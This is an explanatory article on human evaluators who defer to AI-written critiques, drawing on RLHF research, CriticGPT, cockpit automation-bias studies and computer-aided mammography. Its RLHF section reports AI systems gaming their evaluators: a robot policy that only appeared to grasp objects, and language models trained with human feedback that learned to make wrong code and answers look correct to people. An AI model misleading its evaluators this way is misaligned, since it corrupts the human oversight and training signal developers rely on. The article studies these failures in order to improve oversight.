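# Human evaluators who defer to AI critiques: measuring and limiting overreliance

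## How AI critiques enter human evaluation

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs, such as summaries, answers and code. The companies use these judgments to train a model further or to compare it with another. Since at least 2022, researchers have also tried giving these evaluators a list of flaws written by a second AI model. Such a list helps evaluators catch errors they would have missed, but those who agree with it too readily may approve a bad output because the list is short, or mark down a good one because the list is wrong.

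The *policy* is the model whose outputs people judge. The *critic* is the model that lists flaws in those outputs. Its list is a *critique*, which may end in an overall verdict. The *evaluator* is the person who gives the final judgement. An *unaided judgement* is one the evaluator makes without AI assistance, and a *reference label* is the trusted correct answer that researchers score judgements against.

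### Training from human feedback

Most of these judgements matter because they are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Evaluators judge a sample of the policy's outputs. Developers then train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and adjust the policy by trial and error so that its outputs score well with the reward model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented an early form of the method, in which contractors watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in which better things happened.

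The reward model learns what evaluators approve of, which matches what is correct only where evaluators can tell the difference. The policy isn't penalized for a flaw they regularly miss, and if the flawed version is easier to produce or looks better, training pushes the policy towards it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early robotics experiment that went wrong in this way. Researchers trained a policy to grasp objects with a robot hand, and the people judging it watched from a single camera angle. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to hold the object. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

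Language models can also learn to mislead human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this habit, the researchers trained a small code-writing model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Their approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the programs' correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both times, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after. They spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests on the later programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase. After training, the wrong programs tended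 to pass the tests that people think of writing.

The reward in that experiment only simulated a human evaluator, which weakens it as evidence about real feedback. But Wen and colleagues also ran a reading-comprehension task with a reward model trained on real human preferences, and approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often. The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

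### Why evaluators got assistants

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes RLHF's assumption that people can judge the work accurately as a fundamental limitation. Nobody reliably finds every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already listed harder cases, such as raw machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effect on an ecosystem shows up only years later. It proposes *recursive reward modeling*, which trains a model on a simpler task that people can judge, uses it to help people judge a harder task, trains the next model on those assisted judgements, and repeats.

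The proposal assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. Code is the most intuitive example, since a person who could never have found a bug can often confirm it once somebody points to the line. Leike and colleagues warned that the assisted evaluation also has to cover every aspect of the task, because a policy may handle any unassessed aspect arbitrarily.

### OpenAI's critiques of 2022

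Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built such an assistant at OpenAI. They trained a single language model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise the summaries. Because the policy and the critic were the same model, they expected the critic to have any knowledge the policy had of its mistakes. For the same reason, the critic probably shared the policy's misreadings of the text.

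Each evaluator saw the passage, the question, the summary and up to eight critiques. The researchers removed duplicate critiques, sorted the rest by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, and displayed that estimate beside it. Clicking a "use" button copied a critique into the evaluator's form, where they could edit it, but evaluators edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The researchers instructed them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, write down as many flaws as they could find, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. The model was designed to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, so some critiques would inevitably describe flaws that didn't exist.

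With eight AI critiques on the screen, evaluators found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The more telling test used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw that its author had recorded. Unaided evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time. Those with critiques found it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

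Assisted evaluators reported more invalid flaws, about 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2 without assistance, calculated from the published averages. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged a similar share of the reported flaws to be valid, 71% with assistance and 73% without, but assisted evaluators reported more flaws overall.

These results concern finding flaws, but training needs evaluators to judge correctly which output is better. Saunders and colleagues had first tested this by asking evaluators to compare outputs, taking the pooled view of five unaided people as the truth. Human-written critiques improved the comparisons, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to tell from noise, and the researchers dropped the set-up. The fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 is therefore hard to interpret. Evaluators may have seen the summaries more accurately, or a list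 of complaints may simply have lowered their opinion.

In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short public account of the work, OpenAI hoped for assistants that could take on "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", leaving people to communicate their preferences. It planned next to train the policy to give outputs in which people find no flaws even with a critic's help. OpenAI later extended critiques to code with a critic called CriticGPT.

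Saunders and colleagues warned that evaluators might trust the summaries too much. A misleading critique of a good output might also look just like a good critique of a poor one, and without an objective standard for summaries, nobody could settle which was which. They also found that their models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, so the lack of a critique on some point is weak evidence that the point is fine. The task was also easy for people, taking about ten minutes, and the gains might not carry over to harder tasks. Two months later, OpenAI warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

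### One answer, followed through

An invented example illustrates these risks. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file of payments and returns the average payment for one month of one year. The policy's code is tidy but has two real flaws. If no payments fall in that month, the function divides by zero and crashes. It also checks only the month, so a request for March 2026 includes payments from March 2025 in the average. The second flaw is much worse because the function returns a plausible but wrong number without warning.

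The critic correctly writes that the function crashes on an empty month. It also writes that the function never closes the file, which is false because the code opens the file in a way that makes Python close it automatically. The critique contains nothing about the year. It ends with a verdict of "minor issues, 5 out of 7". The reference label is 2, the score an expert with plenty of time would give the answer.

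An evaluator now has ten minutes, the code and the critique. If she gives the code a 5, the reward model receives one example in which code that mixes up years counts as fairly good. One such label changes little, but if the critic regularly misses date errors and evaluators regularly defer to it, training won't teach the policy to avoid them.

### Five ways to go wrong on this answer

Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong and the evaluator would have done better without it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the word refers to behavior, so an evaluator can distrust the critic and still overrely by copying it because she is in a hurry. The evaluator in the example overrelies if she knows how Python closes files but still reports the file as unclosed. She also overrelies if she would have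 noticed the problem with the year working alone, but missed it because she stopped at the end of the critique. If she would have missed it anyway, the critic failed to help her but did no harm. Her label is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires some record of how she judges such code unaided.

Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring AI advice when it is right. For example, the evaluator might spot the false claim about the file, decide that the critic doesn't understand Python, and throw out the whole critique, including the crash on an empty month, which she would not have found herself. She should instead accept the point about the crash, reject the claim about the file, and keep reading. This is close to what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as appropriate reliance, which is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting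 on the difference.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply their systems in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware of it, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. An evaluator with this tendency might check both of the critic's points, correctly reject the one about the file, and submit without reading the rest of the code. She would then miss the worst flaw, which the critic didn't mention. Researchers call this an omission error, and they would call accepting the point about the file a commission error. Overreliance is a failure on a particular item, whereas automation bias is a habit that may or may not produce one. The habit can lower her accuracy only when the critique is wrong or incomplete.

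Anchoring pulls a judgement towards a value or claim seen first, so an evaluator can have every fact right and still give too high a score. This time the evaluator reads the code and finds the problem with the year. She would have given a 2 without the critique, but because she started from the critic's 5, she gives a 4 and feels that she has been severe.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight. An evaluator who believes the function is basically sound tests it on a file with payments from a single year and takes the correct average as proof. Unlike an evaluator with automation bias, she has looked for evidence, but only on data that cannot reveal the flaw. Her belief need not come from the critic. If she liked the tidy code before reading the critique, the phrase "minor issues" will please her and she may dismiss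 the crash, overrelying on one half of the critique and underrelying on the other.

### Whose label is it?

In the extreme case, evaluators copy the critic every time, so the labels recorded as human judgements are actually the critic's. The reward model learns to predict the critic, training steers the policy toward whatever the critic overlooks, and the developer still believes that people are checking. In recursive reward modeling, this deference matters more with each round because the person does a smaller share of the work. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow from one round to the next or whether developers could design the training to reduce them.

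Human evaluators adopt many, but not all, of an AI's suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the model was unsure, 77% of participants adopted its suggestion when it was right and 61% did when it was wrong. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also tended to rely too much on a model's verdict when it was shown with the model's evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence.

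*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a very small trial closer to the set-up described here. Four people rated a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on the basis of one shared AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The ratings based on the critique were closer together, but with so few ratings this could be due to chance, and the two groups were made up of different people. If the pattern is real, hiring more evaluators would not fix it, because averaging ratings cancels the mistakes evaluators make separately but not a mistake they all took from the same critique.

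## Sorting evaluators' errors: missed flaws and accepted false alarms

A critic can miss a flaw or flag one that isn't there. An evaluator who defers to it makes a different mistake in each case, and a change that reduces one mistake may not reduce the other, so anyone running an evaluation should count them separately. The table shows the mistake an evaluator can make for each combination of the output's state and the critic's behavior.

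| | Critic flags a flaw | Critic stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is flawed** | The flag is right. Rejecting it is underreliance. | The critic missed the flaw. Missing it too, because of the silence, is an omission error. |
| **Output is sound** | The flag is false. Accepting it is a commission error. | The silence is right. Failing the output anyway is the evaluator's own false alarm. |

The bottom-right mistake does not involve deference. It counts as underreliance only if the critic explicitly said the output was sound and the evaluator overruled the critic.

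One output can fall into several cells at once. In the invented payments function, the critic correctly flagged the crash on an empty month, falsely claimed that a file was left unclosed, and missed the mixed-up years. Scoring each flaw and each claim is therefore better than scoring whole outputs. An evaluator who fails the function only because she believes the claim about the file gives it the correct label but still makes a commission error.

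The two errors are harder to separate when the critic gives an overall verdict. If she copies the critic's 5 out of 7, she commits a commission error by accepting a false verdict, but the verdict is false largely because the critic overlooked the years. Researchers have to decide beforehand how to classify such cases, or they will count the same missed flaw twice.

Counting these errors also requires knowing what the evaluator would have decided alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study that gave AI agents false findings from their tools, compared each agent's answer with the one it had already committed to. In this stricter sense, a commission error means giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. Studies of human evaluators can get an equivalent baseline by collecting an unaided judgement first or by including a comparison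 group that never sees the critic.

### Where the terms come from

The two terms come from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. They studied how flight crews are affected by having a computer that is usually right. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without such a computer. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what is almost certainly the same experiment.

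Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

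Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

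The published abstract reports that students without a computer outperformed those with one, but by Skitka's figures this is true only for the events on which the computer failed. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the computer responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for those without it. Over all 100 events, students with the computer scored 88.7 and those without it scored 83.7. Someone who looked only at the average score would have judged the aid useful and missed both kinds of error.

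The percentages don't transfer to judging AI outputs. The unaided students missed almost nothing because reading a gauge is easy. Flaws in AI outputs are much harder to find, as the study by Saunders and colleagues showed. A critic can therefore help evaluators far more, but they also have a much weaker basis for overruling it.

Experience does not remove the problem. In a related trial that Aviation Today describes, pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the warning system announced an engine fire that wasn't real. Although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

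In a second student experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 people, who again faced six missed events and six wrong instructions. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told in training that they must check each one. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. A plausible reason is that a forewarned person can check a specific instruction but has no cue to check anything when no instruction appears.

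### Why people stop looking

A common explanation for both errors is inattention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to one that a reliable aid seems to cover. When the aid misses a problem, she isn't looking where the problem is. When it raises a false alarm, she may not look at the evidence against it, or may look without taking it in. Skitka contrasted this with another possible explanation, that people notice the contradicting evidence but discount it in favour of the computer. Putting the relevant line of code beside the critic's flag could help an evaluator who hasn't looked at it, but not one who has looked and trusts the critic more than her own reading.

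The flight experiment supports only part of the attention account. Students who had the computer attended less to the gauges. If this had freed their attention for the joystick, they should have followed the target better than the other students, but they did not do so to any significant degree. They also found the session just as difficult.

The students followed most of the computer's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so too much faith in the computer doesn't fully explain their errors. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behavior to themselves.

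The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An evaluation form in which agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph would discourage corrections in the same way.

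Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and leads managers to turn to training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. Their objection applies well to evaluators with a time limit. Suppose the evaluator of the payments function distrusts the critic and spends eight of her ten minutes checking its two points. She has two minutes left for the rest of the code and misses the mixed-up years. The critique caused this omission error even though she never trusted it, and warning her not to trust it would have made matters worse.

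### Acting on flags and trusting silence

A person who uses a warning system has to respond to both its alarms and its silence. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that these responses might involve two separate kinds of trust, and Meyer developed the distinction into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. He calls acting on an alarm *compliance* and holding back when there is no alarm *reliance*. "Trusting silence" is a clearer name for the second, because "overreliance" can mean following any kind of bad advice. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much trust in silence leads to omission errors.

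How readily an evaluator acts on a critic's flags should depend on the share of flags that are right, while her trust in its silence should depend on the share of unflagged outputs that are sound. That second share is a poor measure of the critic's ability to find flaws when flaws are rare. If only 1% of outputs are flawed, 99% of unflagged outputs are sound even when the critic never flags anything.

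Trust in warnings and trust in their absence affect each other. Experiments with alarms have found that frequent false alarms can also make people less willing to assume all is well when no alarm sounds. If the same is true of AI critics, removing their false flags could lead evaluators to search less for flaws on their own.

An AI critique's silence also deserves less trust for some kinds of flaw than for others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes were much better at checking what a note contained than at noticing what it left out. Five kinds of remedy, including taking more votes and rewording the prompt, failed to make the judges usable for spotting gaps in a single note. In a separate study of a different task, physicians caught missing content about as often as factual mistakes, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.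 Evaluators deciding what to check on their own would do well to look for content that the output should have included but didn't.

### What CriticGPT showed

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared people alone, a critic alone and people working with the critic. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained the critic, a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that everyone who later judged a critique knew what it should have found. The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

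The contractors who wrote critiques had a median of five years' Python experience, took about fifty minutes per critique and could run the code. In the assisted condition, the researchers pre-filled the form with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT alone caught far more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors assisted by CriticGPT made fewer of both than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors. The assisted critiques were more comprehensive than unaided ones but no more so than CriticGPT's. For naturally occurring bugs, judges preferred assisted critiques to unaided ones 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's critiques to unaided ones 62.8% of the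 time, a difference well within the margin of error.

The contractors therefore mostly filtered the critic's comments. They often deleted comments, so they weren't simply copying the critic, but they seldom added any. This could be because they made omission errors or because the critic was good and left little to find. Comparing how often assisted and unaided contractors found the bugs that CriticGPT missed would separate these explanations, but McAleese and colleagues did not report that comparison.

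In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing bugs that the model has invented, but did not report how often this happened.

McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. Much of the gap probably reflects real flaws that the first evaluator missed. But these rates don't measure accuracy, because the critic selected the answers in the first group, and without reference labels nobody can tell how many of the lower ratings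 were commission errors.

In one experiment with reference labels, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. An early critic's comments on both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy, apparently because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either. It is mildly reassuring that unhelpful critiques didn't noticeably hurt their accuracy, but the effects of misleading comments on the two solutions could have cancelled out.

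The study also found that longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims. If a developer tunes a critic to flag more problems, evaluators have fewer flaws left to find on their own but more false alarms they might accept. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would train the best model, and testing each setting with a full round of training was too expensive.

### Counting both errors in 1,000 answers

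A hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers shows how the two errors can go unnoticed when the overall result is good. Of these answers, 300 are flawed. The critic flags 240 of the flawed answers and 70 of the 700 sound ones. Its flags are correct 77% of the time (240 out of 310), and the answers it doesn't flag are sound 91% of the time (630 out of 690). Evaluators judge the batch twice, once unaided and once afresh after reading the critiques.

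| Answers | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 240 flawed, flagged | 144 flaws found | 228 flaws found |
| 60 flawed, not flagged | 36 flaws found | 15 flaws found |
| 70 sound, flagged | 7 wrongly failed | 28 wrongly failed |

Unaided evaluators find 180 of the 300 flaws, or 60%. With critiques they find 243, or 81%. Assuming that evaluators treat the remaining 630 sound answers the same way in both conditions, they give 42 more correct judgements overall with critiques than without.

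Each kind of deference nevertheless adds 21 errors. Evaluators with critiques miss 45 of the 60 flaws that the critic didn't flag, compared with 24 unaided. They also wrongly fail 28 of the 70 sound answers that the critic flagged, compared with 7 unaided. These are net increases, so if the critiques prevented some errors of either kind, they caused more than 21 of that kind. Evaluators also underrely on the critic, rejecting 12 of its correct flags.

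The critic alone would have found 240 flaws, so the evaluators added only three. They contributed mainly by rejecting 42 of the 70 false flags, the same filtering role that CriticGPT's contractors had. If the evaluators had searched the unflagged answers as well as they did when working unaided, they would have found 264 flaws, or 88%.

Critiques also change which flaws evaluators miss. They cut the number of missed flaws from 120 to 57, but raise the number missed in the critic's blind spot from 24 to 45. McAleese and colleagues warned that new and consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse, and this is one way such biases can arise. A reward model trained on these labels would penalize most flaws more reliably than before, but the kinds the critic overlooks would pass three times out of four instead of two times out of five.

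## What computer-aided detection in mammography showed

More than twenty years before CriticGPT existed, radiologists screening for breast cancer had software that pointed out possible problems. Biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which of the radiologists' judgements were right, so researchers could check whether the software helped.

In a screening programme, women in a certain age range have mammograms (breast X-rays) every year or two. A *reader*, usually a radiologist, examines the images and either clears each woman or recalls her for further tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears. *Interval cancers* are those found between a clear result and the next screening round. Their number is the closest we have to a count of the cancers screening missed, although some weren't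 visible on the earlier images.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a digital copy of the mammogram and marks regions that might show cancer. Its developers intended the marks to direct attention and left the reader to decide what a region meant. Researchers who tested a system called R2 ImageChecker in Britain told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. In theory, this procedure can only help, because a reader who has finished her own search loses nothing by looking again at a few places. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) quote and dispute a similar claim in the device's labelling, that ImageChecker did not raise the potential for missed lesions if readers used it as instructed.

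### Early promise and wide use

One early method of estimating CAD's benefit did not account for how readers respond to its marks. As Povyakalo and colleagues describe it, a 2000 study by Warren-Burhenne and colleagues checked whether the software had marked each cancer and how many radiologists had thought the cancer worth acting on without it. A cancer that the software marked and the radiologists passed over counted as a potential gain. The estimate assumes that readers will pick out the right mark among the wrong ones, and that the software never causes them to miss a cancer they would have found alone.

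Tests with actual readers gave more mixed results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, both conventionally and with CAD. With CAD they recalled 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the cases without cancer, up from 16.9%. The software had marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases. Readers can raise both rates just by becoming more willing to recall patients. The standard signal-detection measure of how well readers tell the two groups apart, calculated from the pooled rates, was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, practically no improvement.

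US regulators first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and by 2002 the government's health insurance programmes paid for it. Radiologists used it on 74% of US mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) expected CAD to become increasingly important but acknowledged a dispute about its effect in practice.

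The dispute had sharpened in 2007, when Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of more than 429,000 mammograms from ordinary American clinics. After clinics introduced CAD, specificity fell and biopsies rose by 20%, according to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that this increase could be due to chance and that detection of invasive cancers did not rise. A 2011 study again found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women without raising sensitivity or catching invasive cancers at an earlier stage.

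Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reported that most radiologists who responded to the 2007 study rejected it, but that even prominent critics of the study worried that their colleagues were misusing CAD. Clinics chose whether to adopt CAD, so the study could not rule out other differences between clinics that used it and clinics that didn't. Misuse is a weaker defence of CAD, because if radiologists in ordinary clinics tend to look at the marks too early or rely on them too much, the effect on patients is the same as if the software were bad.

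European guidelines call for two independent readers, so researchers in Europe asked whether CAD could replace one of them. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. In a British trial published in 2008, Gilbert and colleagues had compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison is too coarse, because even if the two arrangements perform equally well, it doesn't show whether CAD's marks made the single reader better or worse, or whether the result would hold for a different mix of cases.

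### Cancers the software failed to mark

Another British trial, by Paul Taylor and colleagues, came closer to answering that. Fifty readers judged the same 180 cases twice, at least a week apart, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

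Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had marked the right place on 10 of the cancers, only wrong places on 11, and nothing on 9. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the set with the marks, and they missed so many cancers that the researchers suspected the cases were too hard. To find out, they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks.

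| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Overall, readers with CAD recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 68% for readers without it. After six experienced readers re-examined the images, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on them. With those removed, readers with CAD still recalled only 33% of the cancers CAD had not marked, compared with 54% for readers without it.

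Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. Lower qualifications in the CAD group are unlikely to explain the gap, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 readers without CAD. The CAD group may have been less willing to recall anyone, since it cleared more of the normal cases and did slightly worse even on cancers the software had marked correctly. But the difference on marked cancers was 9 percentage points, compared with 25 on unmarked ones, so general reluctance probably explains only part of the effect. Later experiments tested the software's influence more directly by showing radiologists deliberately wrong AI ratings.

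The readers had learned in Taylor's trial that the software caught most cancers, and the researchers did not warn them that it would now catch far fewer. Many didn't notice the drop. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who sees no marks may assume the case is normal and cut her search short. They also suggest that some readers saw the abnormality, were unsure about it, and took the absence of a mark as a reason to clear the woman. Taylor's data fit the second explanation. Readers who were unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move towards clearing it when they saw the software's output. If readers use the marks this way, telling them to examine the films first won't prevent the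 error, because they have already seen the cancer when they dismiss it.

### Who gained and who lost

An average effect of zero can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed Taylor's trial to look for such differences. They measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without CAD. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

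The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without. Each model estimates the probability *p* that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*. The effect of CAD is the difference between them:

effect(*d*, *s*) = *p* with CAD(*d*, *s*) − *p* without CAD(*d*, *s*)

Computer-aided detection raised the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 32 more correct recalls in about 2,000 decisions. It lowered the 6 most able readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or roughly 13 fewer correct recalls in about 90 decisions.

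The loss is based on six readers, and the researchers set the group boundaries after seeing where the effect changed sign. They also chose the best readers by their scores in the session without CAD. People chosen for a good score in one session tend to score lower in the next, whether or not anything else has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the correlation only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The result is a good reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

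Computer-aided detection (CAD) correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that readers found easy, but only 4 of the 15 that they found hard. A second checker helps most when it fails on different cases from the first, but most of the cancers CAD missed were ones that readers found hard.

### Why silence misled readers more than marks

ImageChecker produced about two marks per case, and in an earlier evaluation it marked about 90% of cancers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found that two readers working without AI detected five cancers per 1,000 women. At these rates, the software would make more than 2,000 marks on the mammograms of 1,000 women, only five of whom would have a cancer for it to find.

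A rough calculation shows that readers could learn more from the absence of marks than from the marks themselves, which were supposed to be the useful part. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and leaves 30% of healthy women's images unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues put that second share at between 23% and 41% for the sets of cases in Taylor's trial. Suppose also that a woman's chance of having a detectable cancer is 1 in 200 before anyone looks at the marks. If the software marks her images, the chance rises to about 1 in 160, which is hardly worth a reader's attention. If it marks nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 600.

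Alberdi and colleagues accept that it may be rational for readers to be reassured when the software marks nothing, but how much reassurance is justified depends on where the reader works. In their test set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and readers who had learned to relax when they saw no marks had no way of knowing this. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that readers adjust their judgements to the number of cancers they expect to see and the number they expect the software to miss, so the rarity of cancer may add to the problem.

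### Deep learning and the MASAI trial

Newer systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of images. One of them, Transpara, was trained on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, Transpara also determined how many people would read each examination, which older CAD systems could not have done.

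Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software marked suspicious regions only on examinations scored 8 or more, and the radiologists turned the marks on after finishing their own reading. They could see the score from the start. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the researchers instructed the radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

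Lång and colleagues deliberately used the AI's influence on the reader, which most designers of such procedures try to limit. They expected radiologists who knew the risk scores to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

The trial randomised almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to two readers without AI. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The number of false alarms was almost identical, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and the AI procedure required 44% fewer readings.

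High scores were much stronger evidence of cancer than CAD marks had been. In the interim results, covering about 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 1 in 14 examinations that scored 10, compared with about 1 in 5,000 of those that scored 7 or less. Radiologists did not simply follow the software, and in the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of the riskiest group, although they were instructed to recall almost all of it. If they had accepted most of the software's flags, false alarms would have risen sharply.

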